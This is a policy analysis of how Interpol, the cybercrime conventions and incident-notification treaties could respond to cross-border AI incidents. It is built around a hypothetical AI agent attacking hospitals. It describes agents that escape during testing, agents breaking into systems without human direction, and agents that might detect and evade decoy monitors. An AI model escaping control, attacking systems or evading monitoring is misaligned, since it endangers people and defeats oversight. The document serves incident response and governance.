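Each country staffs its National Central Bureau with its own officials. The American bureau is in the Department of Justice and the Chinese one in the Ministry of Public Security. The bureaus write to each other over an encrypted network called I-24/7, which Interpol introduced in 2003.

| Tool | What it does | How B could use it |
|---|---|---|
| National Central Bureau | Links a country's police to Interpol and to the other bureaus | To find the right police unit in C |
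| I-24/7 | Carries messages between bureaus and gives them access to Interpol's databases | To send C the server addresses |
| Orange Notice | Warns of a serious and imminent threat to public safety | To tell other members that their hospitals may be next |
| Purple Notice | Describes criminals' methods, tools and hiding places | To explain how the intruder gets in |
| Command and Coordination Centre | Handles urgent requests day and night in four languages | To find someone in C who is awake |
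| Response team | Takes specialists to a country that asks for them | To get help with examining the damaged machines |
| Cybercrime centre in Singapore | Analyses threats and helps plan joint operations | To compare the break-in with cases elsewhere |
| Data agreements with companies | Let cybersecurity firms give Interpol information about threats | To learn whether a firm has seen the same intruder |

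Interpol used both kinds of warning notice during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 it issued a Purple Notice about ransomware attacks on hospitals, and that December it issued an Orange Notice about criminals who might steal or counterfeit vaccines.

Interpol's headquarters checks a notice before publishing it. A bureau that needs to act faster can instead send a "diffusion", an alert that goes directly to the countries the bureau chooses. B would probably do better to send C a diffusion on day one and request an Orange Notice once it knew more.

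Police officers are the main readers of these alerts. A hospital's computer staff may never see a Purple Notice unless the police pass it on, so each bureau needs a working link to its country's CERT. Interpol first sent a response team after the Bali bombings of October 2002 and can usually get one to a country within a day. But these teams traditionally examine crime scenes and identify the dead, and few police forces could spare an expert on AI agents.

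Interpol rarely adds a new kind of notice. The Silver Notice, which police use to trace criminal assets, is the first new category in more than 20 years, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). It began as a pilot in January 2025, and the General Assembly, Interpol's highest body, made it permanent in 2026. A notice for AI incidents could take just as long, so adapting the Orange Notice looks more practical.

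### From a complaint in B to a server in C

Suppose that B's police ask for help as soon as the hospitals discover the break-in, and that C is friendly and has a competent cybercrime unit. The timings below are invented.

| Step | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals report the break-in and police open a case | B's police | Day 1, morning |
| The bureau sends C the server addresses, the exact times and the suspected offence | B's bureau | Day 1, afternoon |
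| The bureau in C finds the responsible police unit | C's bureau | Day 2 |
| The hosting firm saves its logs and copies of the disks | C's police and the firm | Day 2 |
| A judge approves a search | C's court | Day 3 |
| Police disconnect the servers and take them away | C's police | Day 3 |
| B receives evidence it can use in court | Justice officials in both countries | Months later |

Interpol's network passes the message between the bureaus, and national officials do everything else. Even so, police in country C could seize the servers a day before the company in country A learns that its own agent is involved. Police don't need to know that an AI system is responsible, because breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime in most countries, whoever or whatever seems to be doing it.

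This speed depends on C's police opening their own case, which they can do because someone appears to be committing a crime from a data centre in their country. If they act only on B's behalf, they may have to wait for a formal request for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one country obtains evidence from another. A Council of Europe assessment found in 2014 that such requests normally took six to 24 months. Jetton also complained about the delays and urged countries that need urgent help to contact Interpol's round-the-clock network.

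The network also helps C's police confirm who is asking. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers had obtained customer data from Apple and Meta the year before by posing as police officers with an emergency request. A hosting firm in C could easily fall for the same trick if a stranger emailed it about a dangerous AI agent. A message between two bureaus over I-24/7 is much harder to fake, although an intruder in B's police network might still manage it.

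Police who seize the servers can destroy evidence by unplugging them, because a computer's working memory is erased when the power is cut. That memory may hold the agent's latest instructions and the keys it is using. Police should normally cut the network connection, copy the memory and only then switch the machine off. C's officers might not think of this if B's message described a routine data theft.

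### Other police networks

Two cybercrime conventions provide for 24-hour contact points. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has about 80 member states, including the United States and Japan but not China or Russia. Each must have a contact who can give immediate help, including technical advice and the preservation of data. A member state asked to preserve a server's data must keep it for at least 60 days, so that the requesting state has time to send a formal request for it. Once that request arrives, the member state must keep the data until it has decided on the request.

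C may refuse if it thinks the request concerns a political offence or would harm its sovereignty or security. Preserving data doesn't stop the attack, because the hosting firm can save every log and leave the agent running. B also has to ask for the servers to be taken offline.

The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024, after five years of negotiations in which Interpol took part, according to Security On Screen's *INTERPOL welcomes adoption of UN convention against cybercrime*. The convention provides for a similar contact network and lets members use Interpol's existing one. Seventy-two countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and others can sign until 31 December 2026. It takes effect 90 days after 40 countries have ratified it, and at the start of 2026 far fewer had done so.

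INTERPOL's *Resolución n.° 3* (2025) supports ratifying the convention. Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL Releases Four Approved Resolutions* notes that the resolution welcomes, at length, the convention's recognition of Interpol. Human rights groups, however, fear that governments will use the convention to pursue critics abroad, because it covers electronic evidence of any serious crime.

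Europol, the European Union's police agency in The Hague, has no power of arrest either, but it works more closely with investigators than Interpol usually does. Cybercrime officers from EU countries and partners such as the United States work at its headquarters and plan joint operations. After the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, EU governments adopted an emergency protocol for major cyberattacks that gives Europol's cybercrime centre a central role. The protocol covers malicious attacks that look criminal, but not incidents caused by human error or system failure.

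| | Interpol | Budapest Convention | UN convention | Europol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 196 countries | About 80 | 72 signed in Hanoi | 27 EU countries, plus partners |
| United States and China | Both | United States only | China signed in Hanoi; the United States did not | Both cooperate with it, but China far less closely |
| Strongest help for B | Finding police almost anywhere | A legal duty on C to preserve data | A similar duty, once in force | Joint analysis and operations |
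| Emergency without a crime | An Orange Notice might be possible | Not covered | Not covered | Outside the emergency protocol |

If B and C both belong to the Budapest network, B should use it, because C then has a legal duty to preserve the data. The same police unit may well answer messages from both that network and Interpol's. Interpol matters most when B and C have no treaty in common.

### Interpol's work on AI

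On 17 December 2025, Interpol's Committee on the Processing of Data adopted a definition of AI systems and principles for its use of AI to process police data, as Interpol's scientific adviser on the project reported on a page at the Politecnico di Torino. The principles would matter if Interpol used AI to sort thousands of reports during a crisis, but they don't tell police how to respond to an escaped agent.

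Interpol's public findings about AI-enabled crime mostly concern fraud. Arab News' *Interpol backroom warriors fight cyber criminals ‘weaponizing’ AI* (2026) describes crime syndicates structured like multinational companies, and convincing fake videos of well-known people endorsing investments. In October, Interpol's information security chief, Bjørn Watne, told CNBC that AI mainly adds speed and scale to existing techniques, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. Fraudsters can write to many victims at once in fluent translations.

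This account fits fraud reasonably well, but it fits the AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 less well. OpenAI's agents had no fraudster directing them. Jetton described a danger closer to this one at a press conference in Hong Kong on 3 December, warning that AI can find weaknesses in a network so fast that defenders have very little time to fix them (Adam, 2026, *Interpol warns AI fuels scams, terror as members back new resolution*).

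The evidence behind such warnings is also hard to assess, because they are officials' judgements informed by what police forces report. On 17 June 2026, Interpol released a cyberthreat assessment for Asia and the South Pacific that found very large increases in ransomware, phishing and data breaches. It drew on surveys from 18 countries and covered January 2024 to March 2025, according to Capwell (2026), in *INTERPOL Report Highlights New Terrain for Cybercrime*. The figures end more than a year before OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. The surveys also cover only what police notice, and police may have recorded an AI agent's break-in as an ordinary hack.

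Police have better evidence that AI can help them investigate. In a joint operation, 11 countries used it to search more than 100,000 online images for suspected terrorists. They narrowed these to 6,000 and identified 126 people. They also uncovered an extremist group that was recruiting young people and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia. China's Legal Daily reported in December that the investigation was continuing. Police might use similar methods to find traces of one AI agent in millions of server logs, but this would probably be harder than matching faces because an agent can easily change its behaviour.

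### The resolution of December 2026

The General Assembly met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026. On the last day it adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism, one of several that INTERPOL (2026) announced. Adam reports a vote of 106 to 1. About 160 countries attended, so roughly 50 delegations presumably abstained or didn't vote.

According to Xinhua, the resolution recommends that members do more joint police work and improve their units' technical skills and organisation with Interpol's support. It also recommends that they share more intelligence and work with technology companies and AI developers to detect and fight these crimes. Neither Xinhua nor Adam mentions an emergency procedure, such as a deadline for answering urgent requests or a contact point for AI incidents.

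The recommendation about AI developers could be the most useful one. Interpol's existing partners are mostly cybersecurity firms, which can recognise malicious software but can't see who was using a particular AI model when the break-in happened. The developer can look that up. Interpol would need to agree in advance with the main AI companies on what they may share without a court order and whom it can contact at night.

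Delegates also revised the quality standards for National Central Bureaus. The revision received much less attention than AI did, but it may help B more, because an excellent cybercrime centre in Singapore can't make up for a bureau in C that leaves its messages unread over the weekend.

### The ban on political and military matters

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Interpol therefore won't handle plainly political offences such as treason and espionage. When a case mixes politics with ordinary crime, such as rebels robbing a bank, Interpol has to judge which element is stronger. It considers the facts and the charge, who the suspect is, which country is asking, what other countries think, and whether helping would damage its neutrality.

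An AI crisis could easily look like both an ordinary crime and a hostile act between states, as when hackers working for a foreign army break into a hospital's network. Jetton told The Cipher Brief that when governments report breaches of their own networks, he sometimes knows at once that the usual criminals aren't responsible. He then asks Interpol's lawyers how far it can get involved. His staff may give the country a starting point for its investigation, but they won't say who was responsible.

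Members could interpret Article 3 more narrowly, as they did for terrorism in 1984, when the General Assembly agreed that violent crimes with a political motive could qualify for police cooperation. In a similar resolution, they could classify attacks on hospitals as ordinary crimes, whoever orders them. Investigators could then exchange server addresses and logs without first asking whether a government was involved.

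Going much further would be a mistake. Interpol can include both the United States and Russia because it doesn't decide which of them is right, and if it named guilty governments, it would soon lose some of its members. A loose interpretation of its constitutional limits would also help governments that describe their opponents as cyberterrorists. Red Notice Monitor's *Wrapping Up the 2025 INTERPOL General Assembly in Morocco* argues that these limits protect both Interpol's legitimacy and its safety from lawsuits. Interpol would keep most of this protection if it could pass on technical evidence about any attack on a hospital but never attribute the attack to a state.

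### Misused notices and mistrust

Governments have used Interpol to pursue people who fled from them. Interpol's best-known alert, the Red Notice, is a request to police worldwide to find a wanted person and, if their own law allows, arrest them. Thai police detained the footballer Hakeem al-Araibi in November 2018 because of a Red Notice that Bahrain had requested, although Australia had already recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but he spent more than two months in detention.

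An AI crisis would give governments new pretexts for misusing Red Notices. Suppose an engineer leaves country C with evidence that a state laboratory has lost control of a model. C could accuse her of stealing model weights and request a Red Notice. Theft of trade secrets is an ordinary crime, so the request might look proper to an official unaware of the incident. If police arrested her, other governments might lose their only warning of the loss of control.

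Interpol has several safeguards against this. Since 2016 a special team has checked Red Notice requests before publication, and Interpol's refugee policy generally prevents a country from using Interpol to pursue people who have fled persecution there. Anyone can also ask an independent body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, to delete data about them. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reported that the General Assembly changed both the commission's statute and Interpol's data rules in November 2025. Red Notice Monitor urged countries that care about the constitutional limits to prepare early for the 2026 elections, when all seven of the commission's seats were open.

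These checks can fail when a government lies convincingly, and the commission's reviews can take months. The checks are also designed mainly for alerts about people. An Orange Notice about three server addresses does not put anyone in prison, so Interpol can publish it after a quicker check. Interpol should be more careful if the notice accuses a named company or engineer.

Mistrust between members also limits what they share. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several governments wanted Interpol to suspend Russia. Interpol kept it as a member but began to check Russia's diffusions before other countries could receive them. Members can stop particular countries from seeing the data they supply. B could therefore warn C and a few neighbours without telling everyone which of its hospitals were vulnerable. But if every government did this for every AI incident, Interpol would lose most of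 its main advantage, its wide reach.

### A criminal gang that uses AI

Interpol is best suited to crimes committed for money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic had the account records, the victims had the damaged systems, and any ransom would probably have passed through other countries, so police in all of these places would have had good reason to talk to each other.

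Interpol can also help police stop criminal payments. In July 2024 a Singapore company sent $42.3 million to fraudsters who had impersonated a supplier, and discovered the mistake four days later. Singapore's police used I-GRIP, Interpol's system for stopping payments, to contact Timor-Leste, where the money had gone. Within two days they learned that $39 million was safe. A gang that rents computing power for its AI agents also leaves a payment trail, so investigators could use the same contacts to find its accounts.

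Interpol also helps police train for and carry out joint operations. In 2025 its cybercrime directorate ran more than ten such operations, by Jetton's count. His staff typically bring the participating countries together for five days of training and planning, and national officers then make the arrests. This works well against a gang that operates for years, but it is too slow to stop an AI agent that finishes its attack in an afternoon. The arrests may still prevent the next attack.

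### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, November 2026). Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026). The tool belonged to Binance, and the security executive Ori Segal considers it the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). The thieves could have carried out the other steps without AI.

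Even if a state is suspected of involvement, this case isn't purely political, because stealing from a company is an ordinary crime. Police in many countries could look for the money without deciding who ordered the theft. Interpol would probably find it much harder to justify an alert about a North Korean officer. Such an alert might not achieve much anyway, because North Korea isn't a member of Interpol and would be very unlikely to arrest its own hackers.

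The people who launder the money are easier to reach. In 2021 an American court sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian, to more than 11 years in prison for laundering money that included the proceeds of a North Korean bank theft. In the Binance case, Silver Notices could help police trace houses, companies and accounts bought with the stolen money. But the amount would severely test a new tool. According to LiveNews.co.nz, the pilot produced over 300 Silver Notices and diffusions about assets worth $2.5 billion. The Binance thieves took about two and a half times that in one theft.

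Stolen cryptocurrency also moves faster than police requests. An earlier theft, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea, took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked exchanges to block them. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 28 per cent of the money had become untraceable and less than 4 per cent was frozen. Even so, a public list is a better first step than a message to 196 police bureaus, because every exchange can read it within minutes.

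Interpol could still issue a Purple Notice that describes the sham interviews and explains how the thieves took over Binance's AI tool, without having to mention North Korea. Unlike the FBI's list, the notice could help police warn banks and exchanges with similar tools.

### A covert state operation

Suppose C's military intelligence service is secretly running the agent in B's hospitals. B's police don't know this on day one, so they can properly send C an ordinary request about a break-in. C's bureau might pass it on in good faith. The cybercrime unit would then visit the hosting firm, and somebody from the ministry would tell the unit to drop the case.

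B's request would have warned the attackers that B had found the three servers. They could move the agent elsewhere and delete the logs before anyone arrived. B can reduce this risk by blocking the addresses and copying its own evidence before it contacts C. If B already has good reason to suspect C's government, it should bypass the police and go to diplomats and intelligence agencies, who can also arrange any joint attribution.

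Interpol could also withdraw its help when evidence of a state's involvement emerged. B's investigators might lose their main contacts in the middle of the case, so B's CERT should be in touch with other countries from the beginning. Police in friendly countries can still cooperate directly.

National prosecutors sometimes charge a foreign state's hackers, but rarely catch them. The United States charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, in 2018 over WannaCry and other attacks, and has never arrested him. The charges made American evidence public and probably restrict where he can travel, but they could not help hospitals that WannaCry had already hit.

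### An escaped agent and no offender

On day four, the company in A discovers that its agent escaped during a test. Nobody ordered the break-in, and the Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access requires intent. A court can't convict an AI agent. C's police may therefore have a weaker legal basis for seizing the servers just as they learn how dangerous the machines could be. They would have had an easy case if they had gone to a judge on day three, when everyone thought the intruder was human.

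Police might still investigate the company, because some countries punish serious negligence and someone may have ignored a warning about the test environment. But a criminal investigation gives engineers a strong reason to consult a lawyer before they contact B. The authorities could agree that police will not question engineers as suspects until the agent is under control, although the company would still have to preserve its logs.

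Interpol may be able to help even if nobody has committed a crime. An Orange Notice can warn about an event, an object or a process, so it doesn't need a suspect. Interpol also assists in disasters, and it helped identify the dead after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An escaped AI agent that endangers hospital patients is arguably a similar threat to public safety. But Interpol's constitution describes its purpose as preventing and suppressing ordinary crime, so a cautious lawyer at headquarters might reject an Orange Notice about the agent.

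Interpol could tell its members in advance that an escaped AI agent qualifies for an Orange Notice if it threatens people's safety, whether or not anyone intended it. The notice would reach countries that no AI security institute has contacted. It could list the server addresses, ask police to pass them to their CERT within the hour, and warn officers not to restart a seized machine.

C would still need a legal power to disconnect the servers. Many countries let officials close an unsafe building without waiting for a crime, and C could write a similar law for data centres that host a dangerous AI system. Without such a law, police who received the Orange Notice might have to ask the hosting firm to switch the machines off voluntarily.

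## Why governments withhold warnings, and whether a duty to notify helps

None of these channels works if the government that knows about an AI incident keeps quiet. In the hospital case, officials in A might learn that a company's agent is attacking hospitals in B and decide to say nothing until the company has stopped it. Meanwhile, B's CERT would keep looking for a criminal gang. Treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics try to prevent this with a duty to notify, which requires states to tell other states or an international body about a dangerous event. Their record gives some idea of what a similar duty could do for AI.

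### What a government can lose by speaking

Issuing a warning is embarrassing for a government because it has to admit that something went wrong under its supervision. Ministers who have just told voters that their country's AI is safe have a reason to delay the warning and hope that nobody notices the problem.

The best evidence on retaliation comes from epidemics. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) collects examples of how outbreaks have hurt trade and tourism. Hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the SARS epidemic of 2003. After the swine flu outbreak of 2009, Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60 per cent, although people don't catch swine flu by eating pork. Kenya lost tourists because of a distant Ebola outbreak, so a government's neighbours may also press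 it to keep quiet. If A admitted that an agent had escaped, foreign hospitals might stop buying AI from every company in A, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Governments also worry about what others will do with the information. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) after it found that drug companies were patenting modified strains of the virus. In 2011 WHO introduced a framework meant to secure access to such viruses and distribute the resulting vaccines more fairly. An account of how an AI agent escaped could be as useful to a foreign competitor as the virus samples were to drug companies.

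A leading AI country risks more than its trade secrets when it warns other governments. The warning may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a request to seize servers abroad may give a rival the model's weights. The warning could also strengthen demands at home to pause AI development, which the government will resist if it expects its rivals to carry on.

Fear of liability is probably a weaker reason for governments to withhold warnings than it is for companies, because foreign courts can rarely hear claims against a state. Several countries considered claiming compensation from the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, but none brought a formal claim. A government may still keep quiet to protect a company from lawsuits, especially if the company is important to its economy.

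Lencucha and Bandara conclude that withholding information can be a rational response to such risks, though they don't excuse deliberate concealment. Bureaucratic rules can also delay warnings. In 2003 a report on SARS reportedly went unread for three days because nobody present had authority to open a document marked "top secret". *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* therefore distinguishes a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. A legal duty to notify mainly addresses willingness, so it wouldn't have got the SARS report read sooner.

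### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A government discloses an incident if

*H* + *p* × *P* > *C*

where *H* is the harm it avoids by giving a warning, *p* is the chance that others find out anyway, *P* is the penalty if they do, and *C* is the cost of disclosure. The penalty can be a fine, sanctions or just lost trust.

| Situation | Left side | Cost of disclosure | Result |
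|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 | 9 | Stays silent |
| Discovery becomes more likely | 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 | 9 | Discloses |
| Countries that report get help worth 3 | 4 + 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 | 9 | Discloses |
| Other countries agree not to overreact | 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 | 6 | Discloses |

With the original costs, the government decides to warn others once the chance of discovery passes 50 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 20 would also work, but somebody would have to impose it, and powerful countries are hard to punish.

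The model leaves out a lot. *H* includes only harm that the government cares about, so A may give little weight to patients in B. Officials have to guess *p*, and frightened officials may guess too low. A minister also has a career to protect, so the minister's losses can differ from the country's.

The model also leaves out time. Officials usually put off a warning until they know more, rather than deciding to hide the incident forever. But waiting lowers *H*, because a later warning prevents less harm, and raises *C*, because the warning would also reveal the delay. Officials are then even more likely to stay silent.

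A government that expects more incidents has a further reason to be honest, because it will want others to believe its later reports. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) models disease reporting as a game, and finds that a country reports more truthfully when the game repeats indefinitely than when it is played once. AI incidents are frequent, so this incentive should make governments more honest about ordinary ones. It may not do so in a disaster so large that ministers stop considering future incidents.

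Governments can also avoid deciding whether to warn others by not looking for incidents. A strict duty to report everything they find could encourage this.

### Evidence from meningitis reports

Meningitis reporting in Africa offers an unusual test, because its consequences changed twice. After an outbreak spread among pilgrims at the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination, and African countries that reported cases risked closer checks on their pilgrims. From 1996, reporting brought a benefit, because an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

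*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports from 54 African countries. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After vaccines were offered, it rose by about six points a year. The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the region where the disease is common. A country inside the belt would not have been believed if it had suddenly reported no cases.

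The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the cost. When the researchers used measles reports as a comparison, the fall shrank to about three points a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise persisted. The vaccine programme also introduced better reporting methods, which may explain some of the rise. The researchers caution that this kind of study can't prove causation.

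For AI, the obvious equivalent of a vaccine is expert help. A country that reported an incident could get a team of engineers, early access to a fix or spare computing power for its hospitals. This would probably work well for B and C. It would do much less for the United States or China, where the most dangerous incidents are likely to begin, because they already have more AI experts than anyone who might offer to help.

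### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish experts used wind patterns to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. Moscow issued a short statement that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

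According to the model, Moscow should have spoken at once, because the wind made it almost certain that others would find out. But plant managers had initially reported that the reactor was intact, and the leadership may not have known how much radiation had escaped. A legal duty to notify can't do much when a government's own officials are misleading it.

Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state that has an accident to tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The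 state must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and type of radioactive material, the weather, and the protective measures it has taken or planned.

Much of this duty would suit AI. It covers accidents at private companies as well as government sites. A state can report an "assumed" cause before it finishes an investigation, and it can provide details in confidence. Every member must have a contact point that is always available.

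The convention also has weaknesses. It applies only if radioactive material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, and the state with the accident is the first to judge whether that is so. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for staying silent. If two members still disagree after a year of talks, either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

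The duty covers accidents at any reactor "wherever located", which appears to include a submarine's reactor, but it does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Members "may" report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report those involving weapons. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the village of Nyonoksa killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised local radiation levels. Russia released little information, and several monitoring stations on its territory stopped sending data abroad.

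A treaty on AI incidents would almost certainly have a similar gap, because no major power will promise to report every failure of a military system. A clause inviting voluntary reports is still worth having. After a near miss like the planned boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, the clause would give officers who wanted to warn other militaries a proper way to do it.

Monitoring stations can also reveal an accident that no government admits. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French experts traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and later research pointed to the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger anyone's health, so Russia might have had no duty to report even if the researchers were right. A treaty that lets each state decide for itself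 what is significant gives it wide discretion over whether to report.

### The four questions for disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country and go further than the nuclear convention. Their latest version, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), took effect for most members on 19 September 2025. Officials must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. For other events they ask four questions:

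- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. The last question counts the prospect of trade restrictions toward the duty to report, even though that prospect discourages governments from reporting in practice.

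Officials would be able to tell within minutes that the hospital case passes a similar test. The harm is serious, an escaped agent is unusual, and it is already operating in two countries. They wouldn't need to know whether the agent had copied its weights. The test is much cruder than Gomez and Machado's eight criteria and would produce more needless alerts, but a tired official could apply it from memory.

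After an urgent report reaches the capital, national authorities have 48 hours to assess it and another 24 to notify WHO, three days in all. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials who confirm a case of an always-notifiable disease get approval from the health ministry and notify WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. If they only strongly suspect a case, they "may" discuss it with WHO. An AI treaty shouldn't make notification depend on confirmation, because proving that an AI agent was responsible can take weeks.

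The most useful feature of the Regulations is that WHO doesn't have to wait for the government concerned. It can use news articles, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports, then ask the government to verify them. The government must send an initial reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Before the 2024 amendments, the Regulations allowed WHO to do this but didn't say it should. Countries must also report dangers they detect outside their own territory when infected people or contaminated goods cross a border. Under an equivalent rule for AI, one country could report another country's AI agent.

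WHO filters these reports heavily. Slides from PAHO (2023), WHO's regional organisation for the Americas, show that in an average month staff detect about 1,000 relevant signals, identify 35 new events, post ten notices for governments and publish five reports. An AI body with similar filters could examine hundreds of minor escapes without alerting a duty officer to each one.

However, Lencucha and Bandara warn that governments may punish unofficial sources, and WHO can keep a source's name from the government only where doing so is "duly justified". An engineer who reported a loss of control at a state laboratory would need much firmer protection.

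The Regulations also try to make honest reporting less damaging to the country that reports. A country whose travel or trade restrictions go beyond WHO's advice and cause significant interference must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026). Many governments ignore this system. One study found that over 30 per cent of governments violated the travel recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic. Each unjustified ban gives countries with later outbreaks a reason to be guarded about what they report.

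### The alert system in COVID-19

The opening weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic were the hardest test of the Regulations. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises China's official chronology, which begins with a hospital's report on 27 December 2019. The later dates come from The Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested.

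| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital in Wuhan reports several cases of unexplained pneumonia to local disease control officials |
| 30 December | The city's health authority sends urgent notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | The authority publishes a bulletin, and WHO headquarters learns of the cases from news reports |
| 3 January 2020 | Chinese officials brief WHO |
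| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |

Unofficial reports spread the first warning quickly. WHO headquarters heard about the outbreak from the news within a day of the hospital notices, and Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced checks on travellers by 1 January. Details took longer to emerge. Chinese scientists had sequenced nearly the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but researchers elsewhere could not see a sequence until 11 January. The public learned only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The Independent Panel found that some of the reporting requirements were too vague and that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving virus.

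Whether China deliberately withheld information is still disputed. Lencucha and Bandara, writing in early 2021, note that some analyses seem to clear China, while others criticise countries such as the United States for obscuring information given to the public. They expect the question about China to remain open for some time.

Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* points out that WHO declared an emergency a month after the first alarm. Its expert committee had been divided a week before the declaration. Even after it, most countries did not respond adequately. Better notification would have gained days or perhaps weeks in January, but governments wasted much of February after they had the warning. In the hospital case, B likewise needs a CERT that can act on a warning.

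The panel proposed letting WHO investigate outbreaks without the affected country's permission. Experts quoted in PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* doubted that inspections would achieve much without sanctions, and one complained that WHO would still have "no real power to enforce state compliance". Three years later, in *No Time to Gamble* (2024), the panel's leaders, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, blamed weak political leadership and quarrels between governments for the slow progress of reform. Inspections would be even harder for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty.

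### What could detect a hidden AI incident

Radiation monitors and disease surveillance make it riskier for a government to stay silent, because others are more likely to discover the incident. AI has no single equivalent, and what outsiders can see depends on the incident.

| Incident | What outsiders might notice | Chance of discovery (a rough guess) |
|---|---|---|
| A popular model malfunctions | Complaints from users and odd results in outside tests | High |
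| An agent breaks into other people's systems | Traces in the victims' logs | Fairly high for the break-in, much lower for its origin |
| Someone steals model weights | A suspiciously similar model, perhaps months later | Low |
| A laboratory loses control of a model on its own network | Almost nothing, unless an employee talks | Very low |

Some of the most important incidents are the least likely to be discovered. Radioactive fallout is also easier to trace to its source than an AI agent. The fallout's chemical make-up points to a type of facility and the wind points to a region, whereas an agent on rented servers may reveal only the hosting firm. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken in, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI.

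Hosting firms and CERTs come closest to being a network of monitors. They could run decoy computers that look like poorly protected hospital servers and record how intruders behave. An intruder that tried thousands of different approaches without a break would probably be an AI agent. If CERTs in 50 countries compared these records, they might spot an escaped agent before its developer did. But an agent might recognise the decoys and avoid them, so a week without intrusions would be only weak evidence that none had escaped.

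Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, as a stopgap, that outside organisations monitor AI systems through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators look for unusual market movements before they inspect a bank. This monitoring could show that a popular chatbot had begun to behave differently, but it can't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

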